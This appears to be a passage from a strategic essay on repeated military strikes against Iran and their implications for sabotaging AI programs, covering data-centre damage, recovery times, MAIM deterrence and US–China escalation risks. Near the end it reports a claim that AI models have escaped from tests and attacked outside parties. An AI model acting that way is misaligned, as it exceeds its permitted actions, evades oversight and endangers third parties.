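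A second explanation is that the attackers' aims had changed. Takeyh suggests that Trump hoped to repeat what he did in Venezuela, where he removed the head of state and found a compliant replacement. A government whose leaders are being killed has much less reason to hold back than one that is losing only centrifuges. That would explain why Iran answered the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 with one choreographed attack on an American base, but closed the strait within three days of Khamenei's death.

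The protests inside Iran are a third explanation. Millions of people took part in January 2026, and many in Washington and Israel concluded that the regime needed only a push to collapse. Trump had already said on 29 December that he would support new Israeli strikes on Iran's missiles, so another round was likely even without the protests, but they probably helped turn it into an attempt to overthrow the government.

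The change of aims is the most direct reason the war spread, though the other two explanations help account for it. Killing Khamenei may also have made the war harder to end. *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, by a former CIA analyst in War on the Rocks, argues that power moved to military hardliners who prefer more aggressive tactics and lack Khamenei's caution.

The two rounds show that a government may not keep its aims limited from one round to the next. Each time the program recovers, the government decides again what to attack, and it may see a chance to achieve more. Two rounds are too few to show that repeated limited strikes lead to bigger wars.

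### Does each round buy enough time?

The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs presented the Israeli case for repeated strikes in July 2025. It argued that no single attack could settle the conflict while Khamenei was in power, so Israel should keep delaying Iran's programs until Tehran reconsidered whether reviving them was feasible and worthwhile. Supporters can add that the alternatives are a war to overthrow the government or an Iran that rearms undisturbed. Noll notes that the policy also has domestic appeal for Trump because it avoids an occupation and doesn't require many ground troops.

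The nuclear program is the best evidence for supporters of repeated strikes, since Iran has not visibly repaired its bombed enrichment plants, though the delay may be shorter than it looks because uranium is missing. The strikes have worked less well against missiles. Eight months after the June 2025 war, Israel and the United States judged a much larger one necessary. The 2026 campaign did more damage, yet by November Israel was considering new strikes. The Jewish Chronicle's *Another Iran war looms* (2026) asked whether Israel would need another operation six months after those strikes, and another six months after that.

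Israel killed Khamenei, and his successors have so far been no more willing to compromise than he was. This also gives some reason to doubt the argument that his rule was the obstacle.

### Do repeated strikes make an Iranian bomb more likely?

Yacoubian of CSIS and Takeyh both think the attacks have made nuclear weapons more attractive to Iran. Takeyh argues that Khamenei, whom the attackers killed, had restrained the program. In Takeyh's account, Khamenei expanded it step by step but refused to build a weapon, even when members of the Revolutionary Guards called for a change of nuclear doctrine. He respected American power and knew that foreign spies had penetrated his intelligence services.

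A stronger motive does not necessarily bring a bomb closer, because the same strikes destroyed equipment and killed scientists. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build one, so the critics' claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Outsiders may not learn of such a decision until long after Iran has made it.

Takeyh also expects Iran to stop building large plants under mountains and instead scatter advanced centrifuges among many small workshops on the surface, hoping that some escape detection. Iran has so far kept digging at Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad, which suggests otherwise, but it could also set up small workshops, which would be hard to see.

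Yacoubian's warning about Hormuz has proved more accurate. She gave it in April 2026, after Iran had already closed the strait once, so it was not a difficult prediction. It is still a serious objection to the policy, because Iran can damage the world economy with weapons that are cheap and quick to replace.

### Would a decisive war or a blockade work better?

Some critics reject repeated strikes because they want a bigger war. The Washington Examiner's *‘Mowing the lawn’ in Iran won’t do. Trump must finish the job* (2026) argued in March that Iran would adapt to periodic attacks by hardening and dispersing its facilities, and that each round would invite unpredictable retaliation. It noted that Gulf leaders had opposed the war at first but urged the United States to finish it once Iran attacked their countries. The article was right about hardening and retaliation. It also predicted that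 the Revolutionary Guards would lose their grip on power if the campaign continued, but they still held power in December.

Its supporters could reply that the United States stopped too soon. But RAND notes that air campaigns alone have rarely overthrown a government, and doubts that more bombing would succeed where the intense opening weeks failed. A ground war would be harder than the one in Iraq, because Iran has nearly twice Iraq's population and almost four times its territory. From the other side of the debate, The American Conservative's *What Is Another Round of Bombing in Iran Actually Going to Achieve?* likewise argues that only negotiation or much greater force could achieve Washington's stated aims, which have included regime change, the end of the nuclear program and the reopening of the strait.

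RAND prefers to keep the blockade, respond when Iran attacks and push for negotiations. This is closer to the containment of Iraq than to mowing the grass, because it relies mainly on economic pressure. In October, Iranian inflation was almost 90% and forecasters expected the economy to shrink by 7.6% in 2026. RAND argues that Iran will eventually have to compromise or risk collapse, but admits that such pressure has a mixed record and may take years. In the first two months, Iran's currency has fallen further, but Iran has still refused to drop any of its seven conditions and has attacked more ships.

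### The political limits of late 2026

Most Americans did not think there was enough reason to attack Iran, according to polls cited by RAND, and opposition grew as the war went on. After the Republicans' defeat in the elections of 3 November, analysts noticed a more conciliatory tone from Trump. He argued that the blockade was enough and that he needed neither a deal nor more bombing.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu still wanted to strike Iran after losing his parliamentary majority in October. According to CBS News, the Associated Press reported that he nearly ordered an attack but held off because he could not get American support. His office called the report "total fake news". Opponents noted that a major war could let him form an emergency government and delay his removal. An attack can therefore depend on election results as well as on how far the target has recovered, and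 voters may struggle to tell which prompted it.

If the AP report is right, Israel could not carry out the policy alone, even though its own aircraft could reach the targets. In June 2025 it relied on American THAAD batteries and warships to help stop Iran's missiles. Before striking again, an Israeli government has to consider how many interceptors the United States has left and whether an American president will agree to use them.

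## What would a strike take from an AI program, and how soon would it return?

Bombing set back Iran's missile program mainly by destroying machinery that was slow to replace. An AI program also depends on such machinery, because developers train and run models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the power to run them. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars. But a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that is easy to copy to another country, as is the code that produced it. A strike could therefore destroy years of construction work without depriving the program of its best model.

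| Part of the program | Likely time to recover | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, with a copy elsewhere | Minutes to days | No chips free to run the model |
| Model weights, with no other copy | Months, for a new training run | Loss of the compute needed for that run |
| Knowledge of staff | No time, if the staff survive | Years without a large system to work on |
| Chips | Months, if a supplier can deliver | Full order books, export controls, damage to chip factories |
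| Buildings | One to two years for a new site, less for light damage | Further attacks |
| New power supply | Four years on average in the United States | Shortage of generating capacity |
| Chip factory | Three years or more | Scarce, highly specialised machines |

The figures for buildings and power come from recent construction. The other estimates are rougher, because the best-documented attack on data centres, in March 2026, hit cloud-computing sites rather than a large AI training site.

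### Weights and knowledge

Training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but the finished weights take up little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and can fit on a portable hard drive. Copying it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour.

Developers have a reason to keep few copies of a model's weights, since anyone who steals the weights has the model. If a strike destroyed the only copy, the developer would have to train the model again. A second copy in a distant, well-guarded place would prevent that and would probably add little to the risk of theft.

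A training run in progress is more vulnerable. Developers save the unfinished weights at intervals so that they don't have to start over after a breakdown. If a recent save survives elsewhere, the developer loses only the work done since then, perhaps hours or days. The developer still needs somewhere to resume the run, and finding a place may take far longer.

Weights are also useless without chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A developer that had lost most of its compute could therefore keep using its best model, though for fewer tasks at once.

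An AI program's staff know which designs worked, which failed and how to keep a very large system running. Damage to a data centre does not erase this knowledge, and many of the researchers work in offices far away. Iraq similarly kept its scientists when it lost its reactor in 1981. Engineers might lose some practical skill if they went for years without a large system to run, but they would not have to rediscover their methods.

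### Buildings, power and chips

The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's work, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for individual projects. The fastest is Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis. Quartz (2026) reported that it was aiming to reach one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months.

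Connecting a data centre to power often takes longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. The biggest AI developers evidently get power faster than this. One way is to choose locations where power is easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points to states like Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

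These times are for new sites, and a damaged site might recover sooner. It already has land, permits and a grid connection, so the owner would not have to wait for a connection again unless the strike also wrecked the site's power supply. Large sites also open in phases, so some capacity can return early. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, began construction in 2025 and was due to open its first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026.

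Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A strike that destroyed only the building and its cooling would therefore eliminate less than a third of the investment, and the owner could move the surviving chips to another site if it had room and power for them.

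How soon a program could replace destroyed chips depends on who will sell to it. Even in peacetime, buying tens of thousands of chips involves long negotiations and delivery times, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains. Almost all the advanced chips available in the Gulf come from one American company, Nvidia. The two leading Emirati AI firms, G42 and Core42, can buy such chips without an export licence only until April 2027 unless they become American companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). A country that Washington regards as a rival would find it harder to buy them.

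Chip factories would probably take the longest to restore. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Repairing a damaged factory might be quicker than building a new one, but the machines inside are delicate, and few companies can make them. An AI program would lose no computing power at first, because the chips already in data centres would keep working, but it would then go without expected deliveries for several years.

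### How concentrated is the compute?

Early in 2026, Epoch expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to come online during the year. In September, it ranked Colossus 2 as the largest site in operation, at about 946 megawatts, just under a gigawatt.

Each of the five belongs to a different company, so losing one site could ruin that company's plans for its next model while barely reducing the country's total AI capacity. Suppose a country had 30 gigawatts of AI data centres, which Epoch calculates would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity or 90% of Britain's. A one-gigawatt site would hold about 3% of that total, and five would hold about 17%.

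A government could also move the surviving compute to the developer that needed it most. If the leading company had 20% of the country's compute and an attack destroyed half of everyone's, the company would be left with 10% of the original total. If the government then gave it 90% of what remained, it would have 45% of the original total, more than twice what it had before the attack. Banks, hospitals and other users would bear the loss. It is hard to know whether a government would go that far, but an attacker could not rule it out.

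### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and further damage from the water used to put out fires.

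Amazon divides each of its regions into zones, separate data centres meant to back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual recovery plans, which rely on the other zones still working. The third zone operated almost normally at first, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, but by September Amazon was also listing it as affected.

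The company's forecasts grew longer as it learned more about the damage.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon said about recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours, then at least a day |
| 2 March | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Some data lost for good; no date for full restoration |

The earliest recovery forecasts are in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, followed by those in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* gives the April forecast. In September, more than six months after the attacks, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that more than 130 services were still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi facility and 140 in Bahrain, and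 that Amazon had restored five at each.

More than one attack caused Bahrain's outage. A second zone there failed in April, taking the whole region offline. The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site. The length of the outage is therefore weak evidence of how fast Amazon could have repaired the first damage in peacetime.

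Many customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that the ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational by 3 March, two days after the first strike. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* reports that by September most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The UAE normally has strict rules about keeping companies' data in the country, but it let some companies move their data abroad.

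Customers who kept the only copy of their data in Bahrain, or in the worst-hit UAE zone, lost it permanently, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Model weights would be lost in the same way unless someone had stored a copy beyond the reach of the attack, and a second data centre in the same city may not be far enough away.

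### Why a training run is different

A large training run would be harder to move than the work Amazon's customers moved. A bank's app is one of many thousands of small jobs, each of which can move to whatever spare machines Amazon has in Europe or America. A training run is one job spread over a huge number of chips that constantly exchange results, so resuming it requires a free block of compute of about the same size, with fast links between the chips. Few such blocks exist, and their owners are already using them. Amazon's customers also had other regions that were out of danger, whereas an attacker trying to stop a national AI program would probably damage several sites.

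On the other hand, the slow repairs could overstate how long an AI program would take to recover. Amazon could serve most of its customers from elsewhere, so it had little reason to hurry engineers and expensive equipment into a war zone. A government that believed its security depended on AI might put far more effort into repairs, as Germany did at its fuel plants in 1944. It might also rebuild somewhere safer, since a training site, unlike many cloud services, does not have to be near its users.

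AI data centres also tend to be far larger and more expensive than the cloud sites Iran hit, as the Journal notes. A larger site has more targets, but the same amount of damage disables a smaller share of it.

### How algorithms make up for lost chips

A program can recover some of its capacity without replacing any chips, because researchers keep finding better algorithms for training and running models, and these let the same compute achieve more. The following calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast.

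Suppose that better algorithms make compute G times more productive each year. A program that loses a share f of its compute, and never replaces it, regains its earlier productive capacity after:

offset time in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln G

If G = 3, the program makes up for losing half its compute in 7.6 months and for losing 90% in about 25 months. If G = 6, the times are 4.6 months and about 15 months. An undamaged program would have kept improving during those months, so the damaged one does not catch up with where it would have been. In this simple version, each later milestone is delayed by the time the program took to make up for the loss.

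By the same formula, an attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of a program's compute to delay it by one year if G = 3, or five-sixths if G = 6, and prevent any of it from being replaced.

Estimates of G are uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That gives a G of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that G was about 4. A G of 6 is a little above the paper's range. Both estimates are old for such a fast-moving field, and they mostly concern how much less compute developers need to match an earlier model. The reduction may be smaller for a model more capable than any before it.

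New chips shorten the delay further. Suppose a country's compute would have doubled each year without an attack, and a single strike destroys 90% of its existing compute but doesn't affect its supply of new chips. The country has 10% of the compute it would otherwise have had immediately after the strike, 55% a year later, and 78% after two years. The faster a program was growing before the strike, the less the destroyed chips matter.

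### The amount of compute that matters keeps falling

Better algorithms also cause a problem for a standing strike policy because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model each year, whereas the dangerous level of missile capacity can stay roughly the same. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and G = 3, it will take about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. If G = 6, it will take fewer than 500 after three years.

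An attacker that destroyed only sites of the original size would soon miss smaller ones that had become dangerous. It would have to watch for smaller and smaller sites, which are more numerous and easier to mistake for ordinary data centres. This problem is more basic than the speed of rebuilding because it arises even if the rival never replaces what it lost. It could still take years to matter if the most dangerous models also keep getting larger, since a rival with a few thousand chips would remain well behind the leaders.

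### But research needs compute too

The offset calculation assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same rate after a strike. They may not, because they test their ideas by training models. Some methods that work well in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers with few chips may be unable to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. The estimates of G also come from years when compute for experiments was growing, and nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when it shrinks.

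The effect could be large. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the pace of research varies with the square root of compute. Losing half the compute then slows research by 29%, and losing 90% slows it by 68%. The table compares the offset times with and without this effect, still assuming that the program replaces none of what it lost.

| Share of compute lost | G = 3, research unaffected | G = 3, research slowed | G = 6, research unaffected | G = 6, research slowed |
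|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6 months | 11 months | 4.6 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 15 months | 30 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 6.6 years | 15 months | 4.1 years |

The slowdown adds only a few months after a moderate loss but several years after a severe one. The program also falls further behind an undamaged rival while its compute stays low, so the final delay could exceed the time in the table. On these assumptions, repeated attacks that kept compute very low would achieve much more than one attack of the same size.

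The square root is only a guess. If research depended less on compute than it implies, the times would be closer to those with research unaffected. A developer could also protect its research by taking chips away from customers, or learn from work published elsewhere, which strikes on one program would not slow. These responses could make up for much of a 50% loss, but they seem much less likely to make up for a 90% loss that the attacker renewed each year.

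### Costly, exposed and slow to replace

Supporters of MAIM, a proposal for states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, argue that AI infrastructure is costly, exposed and slow to replace. This is largely true of the buildings, the power supply and the chip factories. In EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called data centres "soft targets", describing them as sprawling, easy to find on a map and hard to protect against drones. Iran disabled dozens of services for more than six months with a handful of drones, which supports his point.

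The argument is weaker for chips. They are costly, but a program with a willing supplier may replace them faster than it can rebuild a power supply, and each new generation of chips outperforms the last. A program cut off from suppliers would have much more trouble replacing them. Strikes and export controls would therefore reinforce each other, as bombing and sanctions were meant to do in Iraq.

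The argument does not apply to model weights that are also stored at a distant site, or to what the staff know. The comparison with a nuclear program is also misleading for these. Enriched uranium may survive under rubble, but its owner has to dig it out and cannot copy it.

An attack might also discourage investors from paying for new data centres. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, told the Journal that data centres were like ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." The evidence from the Gulf is mixed. The Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the UAE's planned AI campus, and Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant, told EnterpriseAM that some developers' boards had become more cautious about the region. Yet in late October construction was continuing on more than $100 billion of major projects there,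 and Microsoft had promised further investment. The Gulf states were prepared to pay for much of the work themselves, and a government that saw AI as vital to its security could do the same.

### Dispersal, hardening and secrecy

The UAE has already begun to change its plans because of the attacks. It had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus on one 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. The project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will stay where it is with some added protection. G42, which leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

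Dispersal limits what any one attack can destroy. If the UAE divided five gigawatts equally among 25 sites, losing one would remove 4% of the total. But each site would need its own power, cooling and protection, and the country would lose some of the savings that led it to plan one large campus.

Dispersal is also harder for training than for cloud services. Chips training the same model exchange a lot of data, which takes longer when they are far apart. Developers can partly work around this, as Google did when it trained the largest of its first Gemini models, released in 2023, across several data centres. A network spread over a small country like the UAE might therefore work nearly as well as a single campus, while one spread over a continent would probably lose more speed. An attacker could also interrupt a training run by damaging one site, unless the developer had designed the run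 to continue without it.

Hardening ranges from nets and electronic jamming, which EnterpriseAM's analysts describe as the cheaper options, to air-defence systems and underground construction, which they describe as the expensive ones. Reuters reported that Emirati officials were considering most of these, along with blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Winter-Levy objects that every extra layer of protection makes a Gulf data centre less profitable. That may deter a company that can build in Texas instead, but profit matters less to a government that wants AI for its own defence. Some Emirati officials seem to have reasoned this way when they singled out military data for storage inside mountains.

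Money spent on faster repair may achieve more than money spent on protection. EnterpriseAM mentions keeping spare parts on hand so that a damaged data centre can return to service quickly. Spare parts for power and cooling would probably help most, because they cost much less than chips and a site cannot operate without power and cooling. A stock of spare chips would be expensive and lose value every year, and a developer would be strongly tempted to use them rather than keep them in reserve.

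Companies have started to be more secretive too. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive said the company was reluctant to disclose all the locations in case "bad actors" worked them out. He also described a "digital embassy", which would let a customer's systems move to another country while remaining under their home country's law. This would serve a similar purpose to keeping a distant copy, but regulators would still have to approve it for customers such as banks.

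Secrecy is unlikely to protect the largest sites. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map showing the construction site of Stargate UAE, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters. Epoch tracks the largest American sites using satellite images and public documents. A site that draws as much power as a city is difficult to conceal during construction, and even a government that censors its permits can do little to stop satellites from photographing it.

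A site of a few thousand chips is easier to hide, since it looks much like any other data centre from above. Such a site could not train one of the largest models today. But if algorithms keep improving at the rates in the calculation, in three years it will be able to do what takes a very large site now. A program under repeated attack would then have a reason to stop building giant campuses, and the attacker would no longer know how much of the program its strikes had missed.

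## Could strikes on AI programs be repeated without a wider war?

An attacker that cannot tell how much of an AI program a strike has missed might prefer to rely on the threat of striking and never strike. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

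Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states have reason to fear it because the state that builds it might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and use it to dominate them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that escalates from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, it recommends that governments make this ladder of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from population centres and allow some transparency into them. The paper presents MAIM largely as a description of the present, on the grounds that sabotage is already fairly easy. But it also recommends "targeted disruption" of destabilising projects, so even in its account states would carry out some sabotage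 as well as threaten it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. The two threats differ most once a state carries them out. A full nuclear exchange would leave little to deter afterwards, whereas a sabotaged AI program keeps its staff and probably a copy of its weights, and may be training again within months. The attacker then has to decide whether to attack again. In the terms of Gibilisco's model of Gaza, MAIM is meant to be the deterrence equilibrium, in which the rival never builds because it is sure it would be attacked. If one state resumes its project and nobody responds, the others learn that an attack is not certain.

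### When both sides sabotage

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful that the threat alone will be enough. He models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses once. Both would enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but whatever one side does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both carry out sabotage rather than just threaten it.

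Playing such a game repeatedly can restore cooperation, because each side can punish tomorrow what the other does today. The following numbers are invented to show when this works. Each year, both sides get 10 if neither sabotages and 4 if both do, while a side that sabotages alone gets 13 and leaves its victim with 1. A side that starts sabotaging continues until the victim catches it, and from then on both sabotage every year. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and the victim has a chance d each year of catching the saboteur, restraint pays when

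d ≥ (1 − δ) / 2δ

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a 6% chance of being caught is enough to keep both sides restrained. If δ is 0.5, the chance has to be 50%. If δ is below one third, restraint fails even when the victim detects every violation.

A government can have a low δ without being impatient. If it sees even odds that someone will win the race by next year with a breakthrough the loser can never reverse, it values next year's rewards for good behaviour about half as much. This may help explain why Root finds that AI-enabled "wonder weapons" make the rivalry less stable. He also finds that repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make it worse, so repetition doesn't restrain the rivals in his models as it can in the example. Conditions for cooperation appear when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology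 to others.

The game shows that a government could accept everything Hendrycks and colleagues believe about the stakes and still end up sabotaging its rival year after year. Because it has only two players and its payoffs are assumed, it can't predict what Washington and Beijing will do.

### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes proposed in *Superpowers and AGI* that the US government start planning for such attacks. Stokes is a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to achieving it, one has it alone, and both have it.

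One of his nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials work through a simulated crisis and decide when and how to keep China from getting AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The possible interventions range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and bombing. He includes strikes before China has AGI, which would be preventive in the strict sense, and wants officials to consider which facilities they would hit, with which weapons, and whether the attack would start a general war.

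Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option with the greatest risk of escalation.

The paper quickly drew criticism. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that bombing Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries, and thought it reckless to attack them over how China might one day use them. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It also warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat next. TechRadar asked how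 anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be entitled to bomb American data centres for the same reasons.

Stokes asked for an exercise and ranked bombing last, so headlines that he called for bombing were exaggerated. Still, a government that reads about such an exercise has to consider that it might be a plan. China could respond by moving important work to smaller or better protected sites, which would make any later strike less effective.

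Some of Stokes's conclusions weaken the case for striking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at an acceptable cost, and would sometimes fail. If the advantage arrives slowly and unevenly, a rival has time to catch up or adapt, and has less to gain from a dangerous attack. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

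The kind of exercise he proposes would be most informative if it continued past the first strike. The players should also have to decide what to do a year later, when China has moved its surviving chips and resumed training, and the attacker has lost any surprise that helped the first time.

### Knowing when to strike

The threat of sabotage would do little to deter a state from racing to build dangerous AI if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not notice the project until it was finished, or thought they could win the race themselves. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have a good reply about detecting the buildings, since data centres are costly to conceal, as Brookings notes.

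A state can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing by looking at the building. The same site can be used to answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next. Finding out requires spies, intercepted communications or the owner's consent, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues ask for transparency into data centres. A state under repeated attack would be unlikely to grant it, as Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its bombed sites suggests.

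Even with good information, a government would have to decide what justifies an attack. With Iran, an attacker can watch for uranium enriched to 90%, which is weapons-grade, but AI has no equivalent measure. Stokes points out that his four phases might blur together if the emergence of AGI is gradual and unobservable. He wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for the most advanced systems, but those thresholds would be useful only to the extent that the tests measure the danger.

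Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a technical problem, meaning one with clear criteria for success. But they consider surveilling rival projects, defining the thresholds for escalation and signalling intent to be "wicked" problems, which keep changing as people try to solve them.

A vague red line may be good enough for a threat, because a cautious government will stop well short of it. It causes more trouble for a standing strike policy, because the attacker has to apply it again after every recovery. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, so a site that was harmless after the first round of strikes may be a target by the third. The targeted government would think the attacker kept changing its demands, and would have less reason to comply with any of them.

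The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who earlier studied attacks on nuclear facilities with Fuhrmann, sees the uncertain period before AGI arrives as the main danger. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that a long period of ambiguity raises the risk of miscalculation, and that faster development could therefore be stabilising. If she is right, sabotage that delays AGI would also prolong the danger. If each ambiguous year carried a 2% risk of a war through miscalculation, five more such years would add almost 10%. The benefits of delay would have to outweigh that risk, perhaps because governments used the time to negotiate or researchers used it to make AI systems safer. Faster development also carries a large risk, because AGI might arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

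### Accidents that look like attacks

Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, including faulty chips and software errors. A government that expects sabotage may mistake such a failure for an attack. Suppose a national program has ten serious accidental failures and one act of sabotage in a year. If one of the ten accidents looks like sabotage, and the real sabotage does too, a government that retaliates for both will be wrong about one of them.

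A state that was attacked would also have to identify the attacker correctly. A third state might benefit from slowing both leading AI powers, and could route an attack through one of them. An AI model could also attack without orders. TechRadar notes that American companies' models have repeatedly escaped from tests and attacked outside parties. If one of them broke into a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials might find it hard to believe that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

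According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help if an accident were mistaken for sabotage, because the accused state could quickly open its records. It would help much less if the two states were really sabotaging each other, since neither could believe the other's denials.

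### Vulnerable projects or resilient ones?

Backups and spare capacity shorten the delay an attack causes, which is a weakness in MAIM. Two RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), nevertheless want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that American progress would continue without disruption and a rival would have less reason to start a conflict. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The usual example is submarines that could survive a first strike, because they meant neither superpower could hope to disarm the other by attacking early.

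The threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while AI projects stay easy to damage. A government that protected its data centres very well would be free to race, so its rivals might attack before the protection was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that fear of a rival's sudden growth in power can tempt states to act before their window closes, and a program to harden data centres would give rivals a deadline.

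Resilience would therefore probably reduce the number of strikes in the long run, but it would also remove one of the few things slowing the race. Which matters more depends on how dangerous the finished systems would be. Frelinger and Mueller's plan is better for someone who thinks the main danger is a war over AI, while someone who expects a hurried project to lose control of its AI has more reason to keep sites vulnerable. If a state made its own sites resilient while insisting that its rival's stay exposed, the rival would think it was preparing to win.

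### The attacker's own data centres

The United States has a great deal to lose in an exchange of attacks on AI infrastructure. Planned or proposed American campuses include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site on 13,000 acres in Montana, and a site in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The institute expects such sites to become national strategic assets that need defending.

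Chinese companies appear to have put far less money into these buildings than American companies have. The analyst Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. The figures are not fully comparable, since Alibaba is only one firm.

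The United States could still gain a larger relative lead from an equal exchange of strikes. Suppose it had 30 gigawatts of AI data centres and China had 10, and each destroyed five gigawatts of the other's. The United States would lose 17% of its capacity and China half, leaving them with 25 and five gigawatts. The American advantage would grow from three to one to five to one. Because equal losses favour the side with more capacity, China would have good reason to retaliate against more sites or against other targets, such as the power grid. An exchange that starts with data centres may therefore be hard to confine to them.

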